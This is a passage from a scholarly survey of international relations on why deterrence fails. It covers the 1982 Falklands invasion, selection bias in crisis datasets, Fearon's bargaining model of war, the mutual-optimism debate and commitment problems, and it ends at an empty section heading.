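Events in Buenos Aires also raise doubts that domestic politics drove the invasion. On 26 March, the junta decided to invade, four days before the large union demonstration that accounts of the war often mention, so that protest cannot have prompted the decision. The junta had originally planned to land later in the year if diplomacy failed, which suggests that it wanted the islands for their own sake. The same regime had also come close to attacking Chile over the Beagle Channel islands in 1978, when it faced less open opposition at home. Domestic politics may better explain why the junta did not withdraw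 in April once Britain's fleet had sailed, because by then withdrawing would have disappointed the crowds.

After the Falklands War, an Argentine commission under General Benjamín Rattenbach questioned the junta's members, military planners, diplomats and others in secret and under oath. The press obtained its summary report in 1983, but the government did not release the thousands of documents behind it until 2012. In *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (2019), Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino used these documents to ask whether the invasion would still have happened without each of its supposed causes. They conclude that the testimony casts doubt both on the view that the junta invaded to distract from problems at home and on the view that it simply misjudged how Britain and the United States would react.

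They turn instead to prospect theory, particularly its finding that people soon treat gains as normal but adjust slowly to losses. Argentina had been declining relative to its neighbours, and its leaders still counted the islands as lost territory, a concrete loss they could try to reverse, even at poor odds. The junta was also a small group cut off from the intelligence agencies and civilian ministries that might have corrected its judgment.

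The testimony deserves some caution because the officers were facing blame for a lost war when Rattenbach questioned them directly about diversion and miscalculation. They would naturally deny having gone to war for popularity, so their denials of diversion carry little weight. Their denials of miscalculation carry more, because "nobody expected the British to fight" would have been a convenient excuse. But an officer may have remembered considering a British response without having thought it likely, and the junta's plan for a small garrison is hard to understand if it expected a British fleet.

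The prospect-theory account also doesn't explain the date of the invasion. Argentina had considered the islands stolen for almost 150 years, and its decline was gradual. These conditions may explain why the junta was willing to take a large risk, but explaining why it took one in April 1982 still requires the scuffle on South Georgia.

### What the weaker attackers had in common

Malin's review of Paul's *Asymmetric Conflicts* lists the book's six cases of a weaker state starting a war with a stronger one. Besides the Egyptian and Argentine attacks, they are Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on Pearl Harbor in 1941, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Pakistan's offensive in Kashmir in 1965. Paul rated the strength of several possible causes from 0 to 10, both in these cases and on occasions when leaders considered war but did not start one. In the concluding chapter, he gives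 major significance to a limited-aims strategy, in which the attacker seeks a quick, limited gain and hopes to make it permanent before the stronger side can use its full strength.

Overall military power is a poor guide to whether deterrence will work. Egypt needed an advantage only along a narrow strip of the canal, and Argentina needed one only at Port Stanley on a single morning. Both also expected a great power to limit the war. The superpowers did limit Egypt's war, but the junta was wrong about the United States. Paul also considers timing important, and leaders in both countries thought waiting would worsen their chances.

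Egypt and Argentina also both attacked a state with nuclear weapons, though Israel has never officially acknowledged having them. Paul's *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts* links the two wars to the tradition of not using such weapons. If the attacker valued a nuclear strike at −10,000, even a 1 percent chance of one would lower its expected utility by 100, more than the limited gain was worth in the earlier table. Sadat and Galtieri must have thought the chance was close to zero, and their limited aims helped keep it that low, since neither attack threatened the defender's survival.

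Paul assumes that the leaders were rational, so his findings cannot confirm it. They do make it harder to treat an attack on a stronger state as irrational in itself. A better question is whether the attacker had prepared for the resistance it might meet, and the two cases look very different in this respect. Egypt's planners assumed that Israel would fight, and they chose the weapons, the depth of the advance and the Syrian alliance accordingly. Argentina's plan depended on Britain accepting the seizure. When Britain refused, the junta had to improvise, and it rushed thousands of poorly supplied conscripts to the islands as winter approached.

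### How far the cases support a charge of irrationality

The best evidence of motivated bias in the Egyptian case comes from 1969, when Egypt's leaders dismissed a response that Israel had strong reasons to choose and had already rehearsed. Egypt's attack in October 1973 is evidence that deterrence can fail against a leader who has judged the defender's resolve correctly. It gives little support to the claim that such a leader must be deceiving himself, and the return of Sinai weakens that claim further. But one success does not show that Sadat's odds were good, since nobody knows how often the same plan would have ended with a destroyed army and no treaty.

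The Falklands invasion was a blunder, and the junta's failure to prepare for a British response suggests that it was careless about a risk that could end its rule. The cause of that carelessness is less clear. Britain's signals suggested that it would not fight, which the junta would also have found convenient to believe, so a hopeful officer and an impartial one could have reached the same conclusion. Comparing the junta's estimates with those of well-informed Argentines who had no stake in the invasion could show whether hope biased the junta. But the junta had excluded its intelligence agencies and most of its diplomats from the decision, so few such people were asked.

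## What the record of crises can and cannot test

India in 1962, Egypt in 1973 and Argentina in 1982 all challenged a stronger state, and historians have studied their decisions closely because war followed. A leader who considers attacking and decides against it leaves much less to study. The record of crises therefore contains far more evidence about failed threats than successful ones, and scholars disagree about what anyone can infer from it.

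### Studying only the failures

Achen and Snidal thought the critics' choice of cases was so biased that their tests were useless. Suppose threats stopped 180 of 200 planned attacks and the other 20 led to war. A researcher who studies only the wars will find that deterrence failed every time. The wars alone also can't show why it failed. If leaders were under severe domestic pressure in 15 of the 20 wars and 135 of the 180 peaceful cases, pressure was equally common in both groups, at 75 percent, but a researcher who saw only the wars could mistake it for a cause.

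Jervis listed passages in which the critics had acknowledged this problem. Their difficulty was that deterrence leaves little evidence when it succeeds, whereas a failure produces minutes, orders and sometimes an official inquiry. A government that drops a plan to attack has no reason to announce it, and a historian may be unable to tell a deterred government from one that never meant to attack.

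The critics also wanted to test more than how often deterrence succeeded. They used process tracing, which follows a single decision through the records, to see whether leaders had looked for evidence and weighed the risks. The records of one crisis can show that a government ignored a warning, whatever happened in other crises, but they cannot show how common such failures are. An average over many crises would also hide the different causal paths to failure that George and Smoke described.

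This reply holds for claims about particular leaders, but not for the claims that deterrence usually fails or that self-deception causes it to fail, because testing those requires comparing failed threats with threats that worked.

Some researchers used pairs of states that had no crisis as a comparison. Erich Weede, for example, studied whether alliance with the same superpower kept two states from fighting each other. Many such pairs never had a quarrel, and Achen and Snidal pointed out that including them makes deterrence look weaker than it is. If an alliance appears to cut the chance of war by 10 percentage points, but half the pairs would never have fought anyway, the true reduction among the rest is 20 points.

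### Thirty-four successes or two

Huth and Russett tried to count deterrence's successes directly. They collected 58 crises since 1885 in which one state threatened another and a third state issued a threat on the victim's behalf, a situation known as extended immediate deterrence. By their count, the third state's threat succeeded in 34 of them, almost 60 percent.

In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) reviewed most of the same crises and accepted only 10 as deterrence encounters, with at most two successes. The two possible successes were an American warning to Turkey not to invade Cyprus in 1964 and Egypt's effort in May 1967 to keep Israel from attacking Syria. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) rejected even these, because the United States had threatened Turkey's economic aid rather than its army and Egypt's success lasted only a week.

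Huth and Russett agreed with Lebow and Stein on the definition of deterrence but disagreed with them about what counts as evidence of intent. Huth and Russett included a challenger if at least one of the leaders shaping its policy was recommending or considering force and there were visible signs of this, such as public threats or troop movements. Lebow and Stein objected that governments move troops for many reasons. They wanted several kinds of historical evidence, especially documents, that the challenger seriously intended to attack and the defender to resist.

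Their disagreement over Turkey in 1946 is typical. The Soviet Union was demanding shared control of the Turkish Straits, and the United States backed Turkey. Huth and Russett counted the case as an American success, relying partly on British intelligence reports of Soviet troop movements that March. Lebow and Stein cited historians who describe the Soviet pressure as purely diplomatic.

Huth and Russett answered that many of the cases have no documents on intentions, and that Lebow and Stein had no explicit rules that another researcher could apply without knowing how each crisis ended. They also thought that requiring a defender to have demonstrated its resolve confused an attempt at deterrence with the conditions for its success.

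Lebow and Stein are right that a threat cannot deter a state that never intended to act. But requiring strict proof of intent tends to exclude the cases in which threats worked early, because a challenger that drops its demand at the first sign of resistance never draws up the war plans that would later convince a historian of its intent.

Outcomes can be as hard to classify as intentions. In 1958 China shelled Quemoy, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the United States helped the Nationalists hold it. Achen and Snidal noted that one study had coded this crisis as a deterrence success and another as a failure, while Lebow left it out because he thought it was not acute enough. Munich in 1938 is even harder to classify. According to Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002), the prospect of war with Britain and France helped dissuade Hitler from attacking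 Czechoslovakia that autumn, but the two countries also let him have the Sudetenland. The data set in *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895 to 1985, treats compromise as a midpoint between success and failure.

Fearon traces these disputes to the theory both pairs of scholars used, in which a challenger can only attack or not attack. But most challengers would rather receive concessions than fight for them. If a defender's threat keeps a frightened ally from giving up territory, the threat has achieved something even if the challenger had no plan to invade.

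### Why the most credible threats can fail most often

Fearon also explains why a stricter selection of cases produces so many failures. He describes a crisis as four decisions. The challenger chooses whether to make a threat, and the defender chooses whether to answer with a counterthreat. The challenger then goes ahead or backs down, and if it goes ahead, the defender fights or concedes. Leaders who make a public threat and then back down usually face a penalty at home, known as an audience cost. An opportunist, who would back down if resisted, therefore makes threats only where it expects little resistance.

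An example with invented payoffs illustrates the consequences. As before, the status quo is worth 0 and an unresisted gain is worth 100. Backing down after a counterthreat is worth −40. War is worth −100 to an opportunist and −10 to a determined challenger, which would therefore rather fight than back down.

Suppose these challengers can threaten either the defender's remote colony or its close ally. The defender responds with a counterthreat 20 percent of the time when the colony is threatened and 80 percent of the time when the ally is. The opportunist expects (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 40) = 72 from threatening the colony and (0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 40) = −12 from threatening the ally, so it threatens only the colony. The determined challenger threatens both, because it expects (0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 10) = 12 even from threatening the ally.

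The defender adjusts too. It has a reason to bluff over the colony, because the challenger there may be an opportunist. If a quarter of its counterthreats over the colony are bluffs, an opportunist that ignores one can expect (0.25 × 100) − (0.75 × 100) = −50. That is worse than the −40 from backing down, so the opportunist retreats. Bluffing over the ally is pointless because every challenger that comes forward there is determined.

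With 100 potential challengers in each dispute, half of each kind, the results are:

| | Remote colony | Close ally |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers that make a threat | 100 | 50 |
| Counterthreats from the defender | 20 | 40 |
| Share of counterthreats the defender would carry out | 75% | 100% |
| Counterthreats that work | 10 | 0 |

The fully credible counterthreats all fail and the doubtful ones work half the time, although nobody has made a mistake. The defender's commitment to its ally was still useful because it kept 50 opportunists from starting a crisis, but lists of crises don't include those 50 cases.

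Credibility does not cause the failures in this example, because a more credible threat works at least as well as a less credible one against any particular challenger. But a determined challenger has already taken the defender's commitment into account before making its threat, so a counterthreat that confirms the commitment gives it little reason to back down.

In all, 10 of the 60 counterthreats in the table succeed. A researcher who drops the colony cases, because so many of the threats there look like bluffs, has 40 cases left and no successes. Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein did roughly this when they removed crises that lacked firm evidence of intent. The very low success rate they found is therefore about what one would expect if leaders choose their crises rationally.

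### Serbia, Russia and Britain in July 1914

Fearon illustrates the argument with the crisis that began the First World War, because German and Austrian leaders expected different things of their three main opponents.

Austria-Hungary's leaders were almost certain that Serbia would fight, and they expected it to reject the ultimatum. Serbia mobilised almost immediately in response, which was a credible sign that it would resist, but they had already taken this into account.

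Russia was less certain to fight. According to the diary of Kurt Riezler, assistant to the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor thought a war with Russia and France about as likely as a war confined to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Reports of Russian military preparations began reaching Berlin on 26 July, and he soon concluded that Russia would probably fight. He then worked mainly to make Russia look responsible for the war.

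German leaders thought Britain the least likely of the three to fight. They discounted several early remarks by the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, with some reason, since the British cabinet was preoccupied with a possible civil war in Ireland and Britain might have been bluffing. Even after Grey warned plainly on 29 July that Britain could not stand aside for long if France entered the war, they still saw some chance of British neutrality until Britain declared war on 4 August. But the warning seems to have done more to restrain them than the Russian preparations, which they did believe, because the chancellor appealed to Vienna for restraint on the night of 29 July. Austria-Hungary was by then too committed to change course quickly, and news of Russia's mobilisation soon led him to give up the attempt.

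This account weakens the charge that German leaders deceived themselves about Russia, since they may have been reckless to accept an even chance of a continental war but were not denying the risk. But the estimate of even odds depends heavily on Riezler's diary, and the Kaiser was guessing in public that Russia would stay out. The historian Marc Trachtenberg also attributes the chancellor's brief change of course more to Russia's partial mobilisation than to Grey. Fearon calls the case supportive but not decisive, partly because nobody can know what an earlier British warning would have done.

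He contrasts 1914 with Germany's dispute with Venezuela in 1902 and 1903. Germany used warships to collect debts after American officials had indicated they would not object unless it took territory. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration. Roosevelt probably would not have gone to war. His threat could work anyway because Germany had chosen a dispute in which it expected no American resistance, and it did not care enough about the debts to risk war with the United States.

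### Testing the argument on the same crises

*Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) had already tested the selection argument on Huth and Russett's 58 crises. If the argument is right, threats made during a crisis should fail more often when the challenger could see signs of commitment beforehand. After controlling for other factors, Fearon found that threats did fail more often when the defender was allied with the threatened state. Geographical closeness was also associated with failure, though less reliably.

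The defender's threat worked in 18 of the 20 crises in which a minor power challenged and a major power defended. The minor powers knew how strong their opponents were before they began, so weakness alone is unlikely to explain why they backed down. Fearon thinks they were mostly probing interests that they doubted the major power would defend, and stopped when it did.

Studies that include peaceful years give a different picture of alliances. In *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson defend their disputed finding that defence pacts deter conflict. If they are right, alliances prevent many challenges but are also associated with deterrence failure in the crises that still occur, as the selection argument predicts.

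One result from the 58 crises favours the critics. Defenders that traded heavily with the threatened state were more likely to fight for it. Trade should therefore have deterred opportunists before a crisis began and, like alliances, been associated with deterrence failure in the crises that still occurred. Instead it was associated with success. Fearon says that unless this is a statistical accident, it looks like systematic misperception by challengers, who apparently overlooked trade as a sign that the defender was more likely to fight. The evidence is weak because the measure is crude and there were only 24 failures.

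Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, re-estimated the same data with a model in which each state anticipates the other's choice. The model matched more than 96 percent of the challengers' decisions, and alliances were still associated with deterrence failure. But it starts after the first threat, so it leaves out states that decided against making one. The close fit is poor evidence that leaders calculated, because a model with many variables can fit 58 cases well whatever the leaders were thinking.

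### What failed threats can still show

Fearon concludes that Lebow and Stein's count lends some support to a rationalist theory of crises. That support is thin, because the pattern requires only that timid challengers drop out more often than determined ones, which would also happen among leaders who reason badly but fear war. Motivated bias also predicts many failures, since the leaders most desperate to act would be the most likely to dismiss a firm threat. A high failure rate is therefore consistent with both accounts.

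Selection can also make honest errors look like wishful thinking. Suppose the true chance of resistance is 60 percent, and five governments with equally good information estimate it at 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75 percent. Their estimates are right on average. In the starting case, a challenger attacks only if its estimate is below 50 percent, so only the first government attacks. A historian who studies many such attackers will find that all of them underestimated the chance of resistance, even if wishful thinking influenced none of their estimates.

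Evidence about how leaders treated what they knew is much less vulnerable to this problem. The Indian government handled a warning badly when it took an operation away from the corps commander who had called it unrealistic, and that would be true no matter how many other governments were deterred that year. But to show that such conduct makes deterrence fail, the critics would have to show that it was less common among leaders who held back.

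Lieberman (2014), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, offers one comparison of this kind. Between 1956 and 1967 Nasser was under serious pressure to challenge Israel or lose his claim to lead the Arab world, yet he did not attack. Studies of the failures to deter Egypt in 1967, 1969 and 1973 leave out those years. Lieberman treats them as evidence against the view that political pressure produces motivated bias and then war. They show that strong pressure is not enough to produce an attack, but we cannot tell from Nasser's restraint how he made his decision. He may have judged Israel's strength soberly, or he may have found comfortable reasons to put off a painful decision, which Janis and Mann would also call defensive avoidance.

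## Misperception in the bargaining model of war

A government that expects to gain from a war would do better with a settlement that gave it the same gain without the fighting. Fearon (1995) built a theory on this observation in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asking why the two sides don't avoid the war by agreeing beforehand on roughly what it would decide. In the traditional view, as Lake and Wan (2025) describe it, a war has a winner who gains something of value and a loser who gives it up. On that view, a leader's desire for the prize and hope of winning it seem enough to explain a war.

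### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side bears costs of 0.1. Both think A has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Each prefers any share above 0.4 to war, and B gets more than 0.4 whenever A gets less than 0.6, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

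The width of the range equals the total cost of the war, whatever the balance of power. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. A's superior strength therefore explains why it gets a larger share, but not why the two sides fight.

Now suppose A believes its chance is 0.7 and B believes A's chance is 0.4. A demands at least 0.6 and B concedes at most 0.5, so no deal exists. With *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> as the two sides' estimates of A's chance, disagreement rules out every deal when

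$$p_A - p_B > c_A + c_B.$$

Here the gap is 0.3 and the total cost is 0.2. If the war cost each side 0.2 instead, A would settle for 0.5 and B would concede 0.6, so the same disagreement would leave room for a deal.

Bargaining can fail even if the two sides don't both expect to win. If A puts its own chance of victory at 0.4 but B puts A's chance at 0.1, A still demands at least 0.3 and B concedes no more than 0.2. When two governments overestimate each other, the range of deals they would both accept widens, which helps to keep the peace. Leaders may therefore often misjudge each other badly without going to war, and case studies of wars would miss these errors.

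Fearon assumes that leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. Prospect theory casts doubt on this for leaders who think they are facing a loss. Suppose each side values a share *x* at *x*², so that half the province is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. War is still worth 0.4 to each side, but each now needs a share of about 0.63 to do as well as it would by fighting, and no split of the province can give both that much. Fearon doubts that many leaders have gambled this way, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

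A deal could also fail because the prize cannot be divided, as in the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Fearon finds this explanation logically sound but seldom convincing, because governments can usually bring in other issues or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Lotteries are another solution, and Mafia families have apparently used them to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. In the example, tossing a coin for the whole province is worth 0.5 to each side, which is better than war. But the deal fails because the loser would have nothing and could still start a war worth 0.4, so neither side can credibly promise to accept losing.

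### Secrets and the reasons to keep them

If a disagreement about strength can cause a war, governments have a reason to share what they know. Fearon adopts the economist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information about an uncertain event hold the same beliefs about it. Rational governments can then disagree only because of private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Sharing this information would reveal a deal that both sides prefer to war.

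States often don't share private information about their strength and resolve because each side also wants good terms. A weak state gains by looking strong, and a strong one may need to hide how it plans to win. Suppose state B can announce which interests it would fight for, and state A demands less after a fierce announcement. B will then make one whether or not it means it, so A has no reason to believe it. In Fearon's model, A makes the same demand whatever B says, unless making the announcement has some downside for B.

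This offered another explanation for behaviour that the psychological critics had described as misperception. Lebow saw German leaders discounting warnings in 1914, but Fearon points out that they expected Russia to threaten war whether or not it would fight. On 18 July the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. On the German side, Bethmann Hollweg concealed how firmly he backed Austria-Hungary because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, and for the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Grey may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

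American conduct in Korea fits this account only in part. China crossed the Yalu in secret, presumably to keep the advantage of surprise, which helps explain why Washington kept doubting China's warning. But the American belief that China was a Soviet puppet had little to do with anything China was hiding.

Fearon's main example of a disagreement about military strength is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government conceded little because it thought that Japan would not dare to attack. Japanese officers had excellent intelligence on Russia's weaknesses in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army, but they had no good way of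 telling the Russians. Simply claiming to be strong would not have been credible, and revealing enough of the planned attack to be convincing might have ruined it.

Wishful thinking is unlikely to be the main reason for Russia's low opinion of Japan, because most European observers shared it and many of them had no need to believe Russia would win. Prejudice remains possible, as a critic could argue, but the main exception was Britain, which had recently become Japan's ally and knew more about its forces. Better-informed observers thought more highly of Japan, as one would expect if the disagreement came from private information.

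### Can rational opponents both be optimistic?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, use the term "mutual optimism" for a situation in which each side expects more from war than from a settlement. If A is confident and sees that B is also ready to fight, A should wonder what B knows. Fey and Ramsay argue that rational opponents who fully work through what the other's readiness to fight implies will not fight.

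They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything. At first, it seems Alice should play with a 4, since it beats three numbers and loses to only two. But Bob would reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, so her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can also at best tie, and only a 6 is left. Two sixes tie and both players pay the fee, so nobody plays.

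The general proof rests on a common prior, which means that the two sides held the same beliefs before they received any private information. Consider all the situations in which both would choose war. Averaged over those situations, each side's chance of winning must be at least its share of a settlement plus its cost of fighting. Because of the common prior, both sides take the average over the same situations with the same weights. Their chances of winning therefore add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. Adding the two conditions gives

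$$1 \geq 1 + c_A + c_B,$$

which is impossible if war costs anything.

Fey and Ramsay found that the result still holds under some of the errors that Jervis, Lebow and Stein had described. Leaders may ignore bad news, for instance, as long as they never rule out the truth and their lapses follow a fairly regular pattern. This is a problem for the claim that overlooking a warning is enough to produce a war of mutual optimism. It is less of a problem for the theory of defensive avoidance, in which leaders do more than overlook warnings, because a leader who wrongly becomes convinced that the defender will back down has ruled out the truth.

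Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), object that Fey and Ramsay let either side impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight. To show what this implies, they model a dispute in which the state satisfied with the status quo can always reopen talks, even after the other has decided to attack. The satisfied state never concedes anything because it can keep talking forever, a power Israel did not have over Sadat in 1973.

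In their own model, B makes one offer, which A either accepts or fights. Suppose the costs of war are again 0.1 each, and A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, which only A knows. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong A and 0.3 to a weak one. B can offer 0.6, which either type will accept, and keep 0.4, or it can offer 0.3, which only a weak A will accept. If B thinks the two types equally likely, the low offer gives it 0.7 half the time and a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 the other half, or 0.45 on average. B therefore makes the low offer, and would do so unless it thought A was more than 60 percent likely to be strong.

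| | A is weak | A is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **B thinks a strong A is 70% likely** | B offers 0.6, peace | B offers 0.6, peace |
| **B thinks a strong A is 50% likely** | B offers 0.3, peace | B offers 0.3, war |

War occurs only when both sides are optimistic about winning, though neither has reasoned badly. It occurs even though a share of 0.6 for A would have suited both sides. B's average estimate of A's chance of winning is 0.55, which is 0.15 below a strong A's own estimate, and that gap is smaller than the total cost of war, 0.2. A belief gap larger than the cost of war rules out every deal, but a smaller one can still lead to war if one side is willing to gamble on better terms.

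Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this answer. Once A refuses 0.3, B knows that A is strong and would raise its offer, so B is no longer optimistic when the war begins. Slantchev and Tarar show that this holds only if there are just two kinds of opponent. If A might also be of middling strength, B learns from a refusal only that A is not weak, and may stay optimistic enough to make another low offer. Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

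Slantchev and Tarar have the better model of a crisis, since a state that wants peace usually cannot force it on one that doesn't. But as Fey and Ramsay pointed out, a rational government in either model has to treat the other side's readiness to fight as evidence of its strength. If A refuses an offer that a weak state would have accepted, B should raise its estimate of A's strength.

### Informed people who disagree

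Jonathan Kirshner, a political scientist, doubts the principle that Fearon took from Harsanyi. He notes that sports pundits have excellent and nearly identical information and still predict different winners. Wars are harder to predict than matches, so generals and ministers should disagree at least as much. Pundits have some incentive to say something distinctive, which weakens the comparison, but officials in the same government also disagree. In 1982 the British defence ministry thought that Britain could not retake the Falklands, while Admiral Leach thought it could. They were judging the same fleet, and neither had much reason to keep secrets from the other.

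Fearon would call it bounded rationality when people with the same facts reach different conclusions because the problem is too complex for them. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, instead gave their two states different priors, or starting beliefs, about who would eventually win. Each state is rational in the sense that it learns correctly from what happens. Fey and Ramsay objected that using different priors was an unnecessary departure from convention. Smith and Stam (2006) defended it as a useful way to model disagreement between rational actors.

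Rational deterrence theorists and their psychological critics disagree less than they seem to. In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay proved that any model in which leaders share a prior but process information badly has an exact counterpart in which they process it perfectly but start from different priors, and vice versa. The best choices are the same in both models, so we cannot tell from a leader's decision to attack which one is right. A theorist who allows different priors can therefore treat as rational almost any misperception the critics point to. But the theory then no longer explains where the misperception came from, just as an analyst who picks a leader's utilities after the event explains nothing about the leader's motives.

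### What happens when the secrets come out

The explanations differ in what they predict after the two sides exchange information. A disagreement caused by private information should disappear once they share it credibly or battle reveals it. A disagreement caused by different priors should survive the exchange but shrink as evidence accumulates. Motivated bias should survive both the exchange and the evidence for as long as the leader needs the belief.

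The source of the belief gap also matters for policy, because disclosure removes only the part due to secrets. In the example with a belief gap of 0.3 and a total cost of 0.2, suppose that secrets account for 0.2 of the gap. Full disclosure would cut it to 0.1 and make a deal possible. If secrets account for only 0.05, full disclosure would leave a gap of 0.25, which is still too large for a deal.

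Fearon supplied some of the strongest evidence for the critics. If private information about military strength were often important, leaders in a crisis should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that they are less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He concluded that bounded rationality might be a more important cause of disagreements about power than private information. Leaders may be reluctant to write down doubts about their chances of winning, and they can attribute an opponent's firm stand to resolve as easily as to strength. Even so, the lack of a known clear case is hard to explain if rational learning about power is common.

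Lindsey (2015) adds to the difficulty of explaining war by secrecy, noting in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. Japan's silence in 1904 makes sense because its plan depended on attacking first. A state that would fight just as well after revealing its capabilities has less reason to hide them, so secrecy is a weaker explanation for its wars.

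Fighting reveals private information more convincingly than anything else, so wars caused by private information should tend to be short. In 1904 and 1905 Russia lost Port Arthur and then the battle of Mukden, but it did not agree to peace talks until Japan had destroyed another Russian fleet at Tsushima, fifteen months into the war. Reinforcements were on their way by rail and sea for much of that time, so Russia's hope of doing better was partly reasonable. Long wars are generally hard to explain with theories based on information, which is one reason Powell turned to commitment problems.

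Smith and Stam's model implies that disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one, and that if fighting resumes, it will be shorter the longer and costlier the previous war was. This is because prolonged fighting gives both sides time to learn. Researchers can test these predictions, but exhaustion would produce much the same pattern, and so would a defeat that finally forced a biased leader to see the truth.

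A single war is unlikely to settle the matter. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if uncertainty causes wars, explaining why a particular one broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The governments could have observed anything an analyst could have observed in advance, and built it into a bargain. Studying one decision closely, as the critics do, therefore suits their own theory much better than Fearon's, which has to be judged by patterns across many disputes or by how beliefs change during them.

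### Need as fear of a weaker future

Fearon's other main explanation for war, the commitment problem, involves no misperception. It arises when both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but at least one of them would have a reason to break the deal later.

Suppose the province yields 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war now would decide who gets both. War in either year costs each side 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.3 today but will rise to 0.8 next year, and both sides know it. If B attacks now, it expects (0.7 × 2) − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, the most A can offer it this year is the entire yield, worth 1. Next year A will need to offer B only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, the least B would accept rather than fight. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so B attacks now.

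Both sides would have done better by dividing the province 70–30 in B's favour in both years. B would get 1.4 in total and A would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 A can expect from the war. But A can't commit itself to taking so little once it is strong. B fights a preventive war because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept more than it fears a future attack.

A large advantage in striking first has a similar effect. If each side would win 65 percent of the time by attacking and 35 percent by waiting, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, and B will leave A no more than 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, since the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

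Much of what Lebow called need can be seen as a commitment problem. Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914 is a standard example. Russia could have promised never to use its new strength to pressure Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but the promise would have meant little because nobody could have enforced it. Japan's leaders were in a similar position in 1941, when they expected the balance of power to keep shifting against them. A desperate leader in this position can judge the odds accurately and still attack.

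The critics seldom asked why the defender did not buy off a desperate challenger, a question the model also raises. Fearon's answer for some territorial disputes is that the land itself is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Israel had a comparable reason to reject a partial withdrawal from Sinai in 1971, since Egyptian troops across the canal would have been better placed for the next war. The 1979 treaty addressed this problem by limiting the forces Egypt could keep in Sinai and placing foreign observers there. The two countries' ability to make peace on these terms suggests that the commitment problem had been part of the obstacle, along with Israel's confidence before 1973 that Egypt would not attack.

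Leaders' domestic political needs fit less easily into the bargaining model. Fearon treats each state as a single actor and deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer its harms, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. A government that expects to fall unless it wins a province may reject a division that would suit its country well. The defender could try to offer enough to keep that government in office, but such a large concession may bring down the defender's own government.

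The Iraq War of 2003 involved both a preventive motive and disputed information. The United States feared that Iraq was developing weapons that would make it much harder to confront later. David Lake, a political scientist who had helped spread the bargaining approach, argued that self-deception on both sides was an important part of the explanation. Debs and Monteiro, in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, replied that a rationalist account is sufficient, though not complete. In their model, a state that starts an arms programme becomes stronger only after a delay, and a rival unsure whether the programme exists may attack during that delay.

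The return of United Nations inspectors to Iraq in November 2002 came close to testing whether disclosure would change an adversary's beliefs. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. American leaders remained confident that Iraq had banned weapons. Because Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, a rational government might have lowered its estimate of that likelihood only a little. But the administration treated the failure to find weapons largely as further proof that Iraq was hiding them. Private information cannot explain why a government would treat both finding weapons and failing to find them as confirmation that they exist.

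## Stress, time pressure and the quality of crisis decisions

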